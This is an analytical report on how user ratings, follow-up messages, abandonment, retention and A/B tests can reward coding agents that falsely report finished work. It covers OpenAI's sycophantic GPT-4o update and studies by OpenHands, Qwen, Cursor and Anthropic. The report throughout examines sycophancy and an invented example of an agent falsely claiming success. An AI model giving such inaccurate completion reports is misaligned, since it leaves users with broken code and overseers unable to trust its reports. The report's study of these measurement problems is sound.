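OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. Before then, it had used its deception and hallucination evaluations more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, try an optional early-testing phase in some cases, and explain updates and their known limitations more fully.

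OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not specify what had changed in the reward.

The episode shows that a model can do well on users' ratings while getting worse by its developer's own standards. It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI combined several changes and called that reward only a likely contributor. OpenAI also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

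The case involved a chat assistant giving agreeable answers, not an agent reporting on its own work. A programmer can run the code to check it, whereas a person seeking reassurance may have no quick way to check the answer. If training on thumbs ratings encourages agents to overstate their success, it will do so mainly when programmers rate the work before checking it.

### Star ratings for a coding agent

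Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence about ratings of agents, from more than 36,000 OpenHands sessions by 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped after carrying out a command, the interface invited the user to give one to five stars. If a user gave several ratings in a session, the researchers averaged them. Their method, PULSE, combines these ratings with predictions for sessions that nobody rated.

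Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and the 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars. That average is high for a type of feedback that supposedly comes mostly from dissatisfied users. A prompt after every piece of work may attract different raters than a small button that people must look for, so the direction of the bias can vary between products.

To predict the missing ratings, the researchers described each session by 15 features. These include the tone and number of the user's messages, the type of task, whether the agent misunderstood the request or delivered incomplete work, and actions in git. A language model judged most of the features, and it was instructed to look for evidence of the agent's failures in the user's messages. If the agent falsely reported that it had finished and the user never noticed, the model would probably not mark the session as an "incomplete implementation".

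The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the rating from these features. Its predictions correlated at only 0.29 with the actual ratings and were off by about one star on average. The most informative features were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to a shared repository. Language models that read the full session did worse, with errors of 1.7 to 2.1 stars, and tended to predict lower satisfaction than users reported.

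PULSE combines actual and predicted ratings with a method called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent, it calculates

estimated satisfaction = mean actual rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions).

Suppose the ratings average 4.1, while the model predicts an average of 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 4.0. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so poor predictions receive little weight. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. If raters differ from other users in ways the features do not capture, the estimate remains biased.

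The team randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. The table gives the estimated changes in satisfaction with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | Ratings plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
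| Showing the user the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |
| Changing when the agent condenses its history | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than changes to the software around it, though showing the plan helped a little. They report that adding predictions narrowed the intervals by nearly 40% on average. That is surprisingly large, because by the standard formula, predictions with a correlation of 0.29 should narrow an interval by only about 4%. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. The researchers attribute the differences between tests to how well the model explained each test's sessions. The ratings alone clearly establish only one of the four differences, users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5.

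That preference did not match the benchmarks. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users gave it lower ratings on four of the seven corresponding types of task. The widest gap was in writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark and 18% behind in users' ratings. Across the seven types of task, the difference between the two models' ratings had a correlation of −0.18 with the difference between their benchmark scores. For the two Claude models, it was 0.66. With seven pairs of figures, some based on as few as 35 ratings, neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

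Users rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although the "incomplete implementation" feature was positive in 35% of rated GPT-5 sessions and 46% of those with Claude Sonnet 4. This does not show that users punished the model that finished more work, because GPT-5's users sent fewer messages (about 14 per session against 19), which gave the language model labelling the sessions less text in which to find complaints. Chen and colleagues interpret the shorter sessions as a sign that users gave up earlier. PULSE did not measure whether the models' completion reports were accurate, so it does not show whether the way they communicate explains the gap in ratings.

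The rated and unrated sessions were otherwise fairly similar. The number of messages differed moderately, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. This means that in a random pair of one rated and one unrated session, the rated one would have more messages about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Differences on the other features were small or negligible. Users who gave no rating therefore seem to have run into similar failures, at least among failures that showed up in their messages. The comparison cannot show that they would have given similar ratings.

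The researchers also inspected 20 sessions with low ratings and found problems including failed tests, missing dependencies and servers that did not respond properly. Users became more frustrated as they spent several turns trying to recover. Low ratings thus often followed real faults, not just dislike of the agent's manner. But a session in which the user believed a false report would be more likely to get a high rating, and this inspection did not cover highly rated sessions.

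### Ratings before and after the consequences

A comparison of users' first ratings with how the work turned out is still missing, but a study of ordinary conversations with Claude comes closer to one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion about a partner without question.

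Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was substantially below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted judgements or taken actions that were not really their own, such as sending a message the assistant wrote and regretting it. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs.

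Ratings would follow this pattern if they fell only when people recognised a problem. A false report that a task is complete also leaves the user with a false belief until it is discovered, so it could keep its good rating for the same reason. Part of the fall has a simpler explanation, though, because Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. The study also compared different conversations rather than the same person's ratings at two points in time, and it could not show how users would have rated a more careful answer.

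Anthropic adds that people who click a thumb may be unrepresentative and that the data probably contain too many very good and very bad conversations. The analysis also excluded purely technical exchanges such as coding help, so any conclusion about coding agents is an analogy from other kinds of conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which learns to score answers as people would, shared the bias found in raw thumbs ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of these kinds, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful ones much, so on these prompts the model did not show the clear bias towards such conversations found in users' ratings.

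## Follow-up messages, retries, session endings and abandonment

Users rated only about 5% of the OpenHands sessions that Chen and colleagues studied, but they sent a median of ten messages per session. A company that can detect approval or complaint in those messages has much more feedback than one that relies on star or thumb ratings. Chen and colleagues advise caution, since earlier research found that implicit signals do not consistently match satisfaction ratings.

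A company that uses messages and silences as signals has to decide in advance what each kind of behaviour means, either with a fixed rule or with instructions for a language model that reads the conversation. Those decisions affect the scores that both candid and false completion reports receive.

### How the Qwen Team labels a reply

*The Verification Horizon* prints the complete instructions that the Qwen Team gave its labelling model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of the team's own models. Before labelling the senior engineers' conversations, the team removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs, and shortened the tool calls to summaries. The model then went through each conversation one user message at a time and labelled what each message expressed about the assistant's previous turn.

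The most important label is polarity, which is positive, neutral or negative. The judge also records its confidence, whether the user stated the verdict or only implied it, the reason for any complaint, and whether the user's verdict was fair. It must cite the user's words as evidence. The first message of a session is always neutral because there is no earlier work to react to. Ambiguous messages should normally be neutral too, and messages that mix praise with complaint are negative.

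The team keeps polarity and fairness separate. Polarity depends only on what the user expressed, so a satisfied user produces a positive label even if the judge can see that the work is wrong. In one of the team's examples, the assistant writes a recursive function that never stops. The user looks only at its first line and replies, "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." The judge should label this reply positive but unreasonable, and the team forbids using such a round as a positive training example.

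This safeguard directly addresses false reports, but it works only if the judge recognises the fault. In the example, the code has a bug, and report A falsely claims that all ten endpoints work. The judge sees the agent's message and a summary of its tool calls. If the agent never tested the two broken endpoints, or if the team removed the output that showed the failure, the judge may have nothing that contradicts the report. The fairness label also matters much less for neutral messages, and most messages are neutral.

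### What the labels contain

The dataset holds 125,528 sessions and 535,737 labelled rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response to it. Engineers in this dataset objected clearly when something was wrong but seldom commented when it was right. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

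The positive labels are a weak measure of finished work. Four of the eight examples the team prints are replies such as "do it", in which the user approves a plan before the assistant has carried it out.

The judge gave these reasons for the negative labels:

| Reason | Share of negative labels |
|---|---|
| The assistant made an error in carrying out the work | 56.6% |
| It misunderstood the request | 21.1% |
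| It left something out | 8.9% |
| It did something the user had not asked for | 6.3% |
| It was slow or long-winded | 4.9% |
| It communicated or presented the result badly | 2.1% |

The dataset has no category for falsely reporting success. One user wrote "Start over" to reject results that the assistant had claimed were complete, and the team files this under errors in carrying out the work. The negative label still counts against the assistant, but the dataset cannot show how many complaints involved a false claim of success as well as a bug.

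The judge also rated each session as a whole, classing 57.8% as partial successes, 32.6% as full successes, 8.6% as failures and 1.0% as abandoned. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds and 90% within eight. In one partial success, the main feature worked and passed its tests, but the user's last recorded message raised new requirements. Some sessions may therefore have been classed as partial successes because of where the record stops rather than how well the assistant did.

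The 1.0% figure for abandonment is probably too low, because a user who closes the window without writing anything leaves no message for the judge to cite. In both of the team's main examples, the user announces the decision to quit, in one case with "I'll do it myself".

The team argues that the labels are reliable because 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed sessions and only 7.6% in successful ones. However, the same judge labelled both the rounds and the sessions after reading the same conversation, so this agreement mainly shows that the judge is consistent. The finding that 98.9% of users' verdicts were reasonable also relies on that judge's assessment.

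### When the user moves on

Heule and Katz at Cursor treat a user's moving on to the next request as a strong sign of success, but the Qwen Team's judge labels a new request neutral unless the user shows some acceptance of the previous result. In one example, the assistant has just finished a feature and the user writes, "Add a 'remember me' feature." The judge labels this neutral because there is no evidence that the user has looked at the finished work.

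Even "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" counts as neutral, since "okay" may only mark a change of subject. A message counts as positive only if the user writes something like "This time it works" or builds on a specific part of the assistant's output.

The table applies both sets of published rules to the migration of ten endpoints. The user's replies are invented, and the entries marked "probably" are judgements about how the Qwen Team's instructions would apply.

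| Report | The user's next message | Cursor | Qwen Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fault unnoticed | "Now add rate limiting." | Strong sign of success | Neutral |
| A, fault unnoticed | "Works great. Now add rate limiting." | Strong sign of success | Positive |
| A, fault discovered | A pasted stack trace | Sign of failure | Negative |
| B | "Leave those two and add rate limiting." | Strong sign of success | Neutral |
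| B | "Now fix the other two." | Not published | Probably neutral |
| B | "You still haven't done the other two." | Not published | Negative |
| B | "Use the cause you found to fix the other two." | Not published | Probably positive |

Cursor's rule counts a false report as a success if the user doesn't notice that it is false. The Qwen Team's rule usually gives such a report no credit, although the team still trains the model to imitate neutral rounds. Under both rules, the report counts against the agent if the user discovers the fault and pastes in an error.

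The candid report B is harder to score. The last three replies in the table all ask for the same work, but they could receive three different labels under the Qwen Team's instructions. "You still haven't" is nearly identical to a phrase the team lists as typical of complaints about missing work. The agent had already disclosed the missing work, but polarity depends only on the user's message, so the disclosure doesn't change it. The judge could mark the complaint as unreasonable, but it might equally find it fair, since the user did ask for all ten endpoints.

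The two rules also serve different purposes. Heule and Katz describe using theirs to compare versions of Cursor's harness, which requires only an average over many users. People with broken code are more likely to complain than people with working code, so moving on is probably a useful sign on average. It becomes misleading if one version makes more false claims than the other, because some users will believe those claims and move on. The Qwen Team has more reason to be cautious because it trains on the labels of individual rounds, where a mistaken positive label would reward a faulty response.

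That caution is incomplete, because the team also collects pairs of a response that the user rejected and a correction that the user accepted. It found 9,253 pairs that it considers usable for training. A neutral reply counts as acceptance unless the user goes on rejecting the work. If the user complains that two endpoints are broken, the agent falsely reports fixing them, and the user then asks for something else, the false report could enter the data as the preferred response.

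### Pushback and interruptions

Baumann and colleagues found that users in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions pushed back with a message after 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%, for a total of 50.2% of turns.

The pushback rate is more than twice the Qwen Team's 20.0% of negative rounds, partly because the two teams define an objection differently. Baumann and colleagues count it as pushback when the user changes the requirements partway through, as in "on second thought, skip the tests". The Qwen Team labels an openly stated change of mind as neutral if the user shows no dissatisfaction. The two teams also studied different users and agents. Neither figure is a failure rate. A company could roughly halve or double its apparent complaint rate by rewriting its judge's instructions.

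The SWE-chat classifier agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. Two human annotators working separately agreed with each other 94% of the time.

The kind of work also affects the rate. Pushback reached 74% for work on user interfaces and for a group of debugging tasks mostly from Entire's own repository. Users can see the faults in an interface, so they may catch more of them. They also have preferences about layout and colour that no agent could guess. A company that compared two agents without balancing their tasks could conclude that one agent was better when it had only been given different work.

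Pushback can expose a false report when the user checks the result. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot showing that the feature is still broken.

Users interrupt while the agent is still working, before it has written a completion report, and often in response to a plan. In SWE-chat, the step at which Claude Code presents its finished plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. In those cases the user stepped in before the agent had changed any code, so the interruption is weak evidence of the quality of finished work.

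Experienced users also interrupt more, about 9% of the time against 5% for new users in Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says these users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same study shows that they do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rate nearly doubles but rises by only four percentage points. If a company counted every interruption as a failure, its agent would appear to do worse with experienced users.

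Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this in about 3% of turns in SWE-chat, a much lower share than Anthropic had found. Users don't always welcome it. The Qwen Team's examples of complaints about inefficiency include "Do NOT wait for me" and "I'm going crazy, you stop after every sentence now". Asking a question is different from reporting unfinished work, and some of those pauses were no doubt needless. But a reward based on such messages could teach an agent to avoid stopping early, even when it has good reason to stop.

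### What a retry can mean

A retry often follows a real failure. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a user sends exactly the same command for the third time because the assistant keeps departing from the expected procedure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also counts repeated attempts as evidence of failure.

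A message similar to the previous one can mean that the user has refined the request. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the assistant produces a login page with a "remember me" option, as requested, and the user then asks it to change the option to automatic login. The team tells its judge to label this neutral, because the assistant had followed the original instruction. A simpler method that compared the wording of successive requests might count it as a retry.

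A retry can also be a request to finish work that a candid report said was incomplete. After report B, the user might write, "Migrate the two remaining endpoints." This repeats part of the original request, so a simple counter would record one retry. After report A, the counter would record none, although the code is identical. If the user finds the fault a week later, they will probably ask for the repair in a new session, and the company may never connect that request with the original report.

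A model that reads the whole conversation can avoid this mistake, because the agent's message lists the remaining work. It still needs instructions for handling this case. The Qwen Team's calibration examples cover new requests, changed requests and complaints about omissions, but none shows a user asking for work that the assistant had said was unfinished.

### What a silent ending can mean

At least six different events can lead a user to stop sending messages in a session, and the company may be able to tell some of them apart by what happens afterwards.

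| What happened | What the company might see later |
|---|---|
| The user got what they wanted | The code enters the project and stays there |
| Something else interrupted the user | The same task resumes |
| The user gave up | The agent's changes disappear and the task stops |
| The user fixed the work by hand | Human edits replace part of the agent's code |
| The user switched to another tool | Little or nothing, if the work continues elsewhere |
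| The user believed a false report | The code enters the project and stays there until somebody finds the fault |

The first and last rows look the same while the fault stays hidden. More data about the other four would help a company recognise dissatisfied users, but would not help it distinguish satisfied users from deceived ones.

Search engines faced a simpler version of this problem. Their operators treated a search without a click as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a person who searches for the weather may read the forecast on the results page and have no reason to click, which they called good abandonment. They sampled 3,600 queries from Google's logs where the user neither clicked on anything nor searched again within 24 hours.

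The share of these abandoned queries that a results page could have answered ranged from 19% for computer searches in Japan to 55% for mobile searches in the United States. Li and colleagues meant these figures as upper bounds, since they judged the queries by what an ideal results page could answer. Among the queries that such a page could have answered, the pages Google actually returned had clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of computer searches and 70% of mobile ones. They concluded that it was a mistake to treat all abandonment as negative.

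The same conclusion applies to coding agents, but the remedy is harder. Someone who reads an exchange rate on a results page has the answer, while someone who reads an agent's report that all ten endpoints work still doesn't know whether they do. If a company counted silence after a confident answer as good abandonment, it would also count every false report that the user believed.

### Abandoned sessions that nobody records

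Some abandoned sessions are missing from the data used to measure quality. SWE-chat, for instance, lacks the sessions that ended without a commit. A language model scored the remaining sessions for success on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2.

Baumann and colleagues calculated how far the missing sessions could lower that figure. If a share *a* of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true mean would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*).

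| Share of sessions abandoned and unrecorded | Mean success score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Baumann and colleagues do not claim that any of these shares is the real one. Scoring an abandoned session as zero is also harsh, because the user may still have learned something from it. If 20% of sessions were missing but each deserved 40 points instead of zero, the mean would be 66.6 rather than 58.6.

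The scoring model's instructions also require it to give heavy weight to how the session ends. It counts in the agent's favour if the user moves to a new topic or signs off, and against the agent if the user silently leaves after an unresolved error. This is a sensible way to interpret silence, but it depends on the error being apparent in the conversation.

Suppose a user reads report A or report B and leaves without replying. After report A, every request appears to have been resolved, so the session could score above 90. Report B discloses two failures, and the scoring instructions reserve 70 to 89 for sessions with only minor problems left and 50 to 69 for those in which a significant part of the task is incomplete. The session with report B would therefore probably score lower, even though the code is identical. The mistake is A's high score, since B's low score is a fair assessment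 of the work. The scoring model also gets a summary of the tool calls, which might reveal the failures, but it consists mainly of counts of the tools used.

Baumann and colleagues use the scores to find failed sessions, not to train an agent, though they suggest that such scores could help build reward models. They caution against taking the labels at face value. Even human annotators found the task difficult. When two of them independently scored the same 90 sessions, the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

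Anthropic handles the same uncertainty with two standards of success. For the looser one, a model reads the conversation and judges whether the user achieved their goal. The stricter one, verified success, also requires firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or explicit confirmation from the user. Anthropic also rated how much expertise each user showed in the task. Among novices' sessions, 77% were at least partly successful, but only 15% were verified successes. For users of intermediate or higher expertise, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%.

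Part of this gap comes from sessions that succeeded only partially. The rest comes from sessions that looked successful but contained no firm evidence of success, and these could easily include false reports that went unnoticed. The stricter standard is also biased, because it favours users who say when they are happy. People in management had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

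Anthropic counts a session as abandoned only if it ran into visible trouble, failed entirely and produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5–7%. This definition excludes users who left satisfied. But visible trouble means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or an unhappy user, and a session in which a novice believes a false report of success may show none of these. Anthropic did not observe whether people later used or discarded the code.

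### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how many failures are invisible, meaning that something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which people used ChatGPT for free and agreed to the release of their conversations.

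Potts and Sudhof labelled the conversations in two stages. First, language models marked specific events in each turn, such as a user expressing frustration or the assistant acknowledging a correction. Then Claude Opus 4.6 used a short summary of those events, without the conversation itself, to decide whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible. They chose this method because two models agreed on 94% of their decisions about failure when they used the summaries and on 86% when they read the conversations. However, using the same summary makes agreement easier, and agreement does not show that the decisions were correct.

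The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. A company that looked only for complaints, corrections and angry wording would therefore have missed most of them.

Three patterns were especially common. The most frequent was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, where the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. In the silent mismatch, the assistant answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that nobody objects. In the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The confidence trap is the closest of the three to report A.

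The 79% needs some qualification, because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, invisible failures made up 50% of the total. That is still a large share, and it is a better guide to what a company can learn from follow-up messages.

Potts and Sudhof also checked whether the result depended on old models. They had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 conversations that each had a single user message. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is weak evidence about users, because no user read the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

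Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the answers more easily and are inclined to object when something is wrong. Follow-up messages are therefore probably a better signal for coding than for most other uses. But these programmers were using a chatbot and had to run the code themselves. A coding agent can run the code and report the result, which gives its user less reason to check.

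## Retention and A/B tests in choosing which version ships

A company that runs many A/B tests in a row can change an agent a great deal without any training, because engineers build each new set of candidates on the previous winner. The candidates may differ in model, prompt or harness.

### How repeated selection can change an agent's reports

Suppose a company tests 30 changes to its agent's instructions and ships each one that raises the share of users who move on to a new request. The engineers only want to make the agent faster or better at finding files. But each change also makes the agent's completion reports slightly more confident or slightly more cautious, with equal probability.

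Suppose more confident reports raise the metric by 0.1 percentage points, because a few more users take the work as finished, and more cautious reports lower it by 0.1 points. The intended part of the change is also equally likely to raise the metric by 0.2 points, leave it unchanged or lower it by 0.2 points.

| Intended part of the change | With more confident reports | With more cautious reports |
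|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.3, ships | +0.1, ships |
| 0 | +0.1, ships | −0.1, rejected |
| −0.2 | −0.1, rejected | −0.3, rejected |

On average, 15 of the 30 changes ship. Ten of those make reports more confident and five make them more cautious. The metric rises by 2.5 points, of which 0.5 comes from the tone of the reports. Nobody asked for more confident reports, and the shift in any one test is too small to attract attention.

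If most users checked the work immediately and disliked finding false claims, confident reports would lower the metric, and the same process would make the agent more cautious. Real tests are also noisy, so a company would often misjudge effects this small, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

### What Cursor's tests can detect

Cursor's A/B tests of its harness measure keep rate and use a language model to interpret users' replies. They also record latency, token efficiency, the number of tool calls and how often the system can reuse cached text. Heule and Katz consider these last four measures useful, but think they can't show whether the agent did a good job.

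The more expensive summarising model that Cursor shelved could have affected completion reports, because a summary replaces the agent's full record of a long session. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the agent may later report that everything works. A user who doesn't notice will keep the code and move on, so two summarisers could score the same even if one led to less accurate reports. Heule and Katz give no sign that this happened, but none of the metrics they list would have revealed it.

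Another test concerned semantic search, which finds code by its meaning instead of its exact wording. In November 2025, Cursor announced that the tool made its agent 12.5% more accurate. The effects on live users were smaller, partly because many requests don't need the tool. According to AI Engineer's summary of the A/B test, in which both groups used the same model, code retention was 2.6% higher with the tool in repositories of at least 1,000 files, and dissatisfied requests were 2.2% higher without it. Code retention here means code that stays in the project, not users who come back.

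If an improvement in ability moves the live metrics by only two or three per cent, a change in how carefully users check the work could easily hide it or be mistaken for it. In the invented keep-rate example, better checking alone lowered keep rate by twelve points.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Companies can also measure session continuation, for example by counting turns or the share of users who send another message. More turns may mean that the user is getting a lot done or that the work is still broken. In the example of the ten endpoints, the user needs one more turn after the candid report to request the last two, but may need five turns of debugging after the false report, once the errors appear. A company that treats more turns as better rewards the false report for the debugging it caused, while a company that treats fewer turns as better penalizes the candid report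 for prompting a reasonable request.

OpenAI has taken the second view of time spent in ChatGPT, writing that less of it is often a sign that the product worked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how engagement and benefit can part. Their user scrolls through a feed of posts or videos and has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and would like to stop when the session is no longer worthwhile. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item and, if the item appeals to it, moves on to the next before the reflective self can intervene. The model uses four quantities:

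- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self remains interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

The session has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, the user has had enough but impulse keeps the session going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W*. Therefore

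expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows the calculation for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
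| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still to put down | 4/5 | 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user benefits twice as much in the second. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them. In the last row, the company has made sessions as long as it can by raising *p*, and the user gets nothing from them. If it raises *p* further, the user quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

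Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to benefit but mistakenly infers what they want from their behaviour.

Longer sessions can still be a good sign. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, length and benefit rise together up to a point. For example, if *v* starts at 1.5 and rises by half of any increase in *p*, the benefit peaks at about 2.8 when sessions last 5.6 items. It falls to zero at about 9.5 items, which is again the longest session the company can achieve.

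The model describes entertainment, and programmers probably send extra messages more often because something is broken than on impulse. But the company still faces the same problem, because the same number can have two causes that call for opposite decisions.

Optimising for the long term may reduce the conflict between engagement and user benefit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) analyses a recommendation system that learns users' tastes from their choices. Maximising engagement signals can greatly reduce the benefit to users, but a platform that gives enough weight to long-term results can come close to the best achievable levels of both.

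### Why return visits could punish false reports

A company can measure retention over a day, a week, a month or a subscription year, and a longer period gives users more time to find hidden faults. If an agent falsely reports that a migration succeeded, a user who finds the broken endpoints a week later can still stop using the agent.

Return visits also contain information that session length lacks, because in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues the user's reflective self decides whether to visit. But that self returns whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so a product with a benefit of 2.5 would have the same retention as one with a benefit of 0.5. The model also assumes that users estimate their benefit accurately, and they can't do so after a false report from the assistant until they discover that it is false.

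Even when users discover that a report was false, the effect on retention may be small. Suppose a new version gives one extra user in ten a false report during a month. Half of those users find out, and a tenth of those who find out leave because of it. Retention then falls by half a percentage point. If about 60% of users normally return, an A/B test needs roughly 150,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. Some users may also leave after an honest report that the job is unfinished, to try a rival that promises to finish it.

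A company that waited three months to see whether users stayed would often be judging a model it had already replaced. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Vercel, a cloud platform for developers, found that AI models have a half-life of only six weeks. Most of the AI traffic Vercel measured ran on models less than two months old.

A user can also return to a product without returning to the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that sends some requests to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, so a user who comes back may have used both. Cursor offers models from several companies, so its users can leave a model without leaving Cursor. Heule and Katz generally advise against changing models in the middle of a conversation, because it makes the next turn slower and more expensive. A programmer whose employer chose the tool may not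 be free to stop using it.

Competitors' releases affect retention too. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a working paper that used payment card data on 174 million consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year, and switching rose sharply around major model releases. These were consumer subscriptions, not coding tools, but a competitor's release during an A/B test could plausibly affect a coding agent's retention more than a modest difference in candour would.

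### Amplitude's figures on habit and first impressions

Amplitude, a product analytics company, compared user retention with automated quality scores for sessions with its own agent, which builds charts and dashboards. Goel and Hegde, in *The Eval Signal That Predicts 3x Agent Retention*, studied more than 20,000 people who already used Amplitude regularly before the agent launched. They sorted users into four groups by session quality, including one called "Silent Fail". Among established users of the agent, the four groups' return rates were within 5% of each other. The most loyal users had the most bad sessions, probably because they used the agent most and gave it the hardest tasks.

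The first session mattered much more. Among people who first tried the agent in early 2026, those who had a good first session and saved something the agent made were about 3.6 times as likely to return to it a week later as those whose first session contained a failure. After four weeks, they were still three times as likely.

This correlation comes from one vendor, which published it to promote its own analytics product, and it concerns a data-analysis agent. Users who saved a chart may have arrived with a task that suited the agent, so the figures don't show that improving first sessions would triple retention.

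They do illustrate why the choice of measure matters. A bad first session made people less likely to return to the agent but did not drive them away from Amplitude, so a company that tracked only visits to the whole product would have missed the problem. If early impressions decide whether people stay, selecting versions for new users' retention rewards a first session that appears successful. A version that falsely reported success could still be selected if users discovered the fault only after they had formed a habit of using the agent.

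### Return visits and the choice of ChatGPT versions

The best-documented case of return visits influencing a release comes from ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used it, which was controversial inside OpenAI. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

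For that month's update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to choose a handful, then tried these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, and it became the sycophantic update that the company withdrew within days.

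OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, even though GG was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. GG had also brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. Each version combines many traits, so a company that picks the best version overall may have to accept some traits it dislikes.

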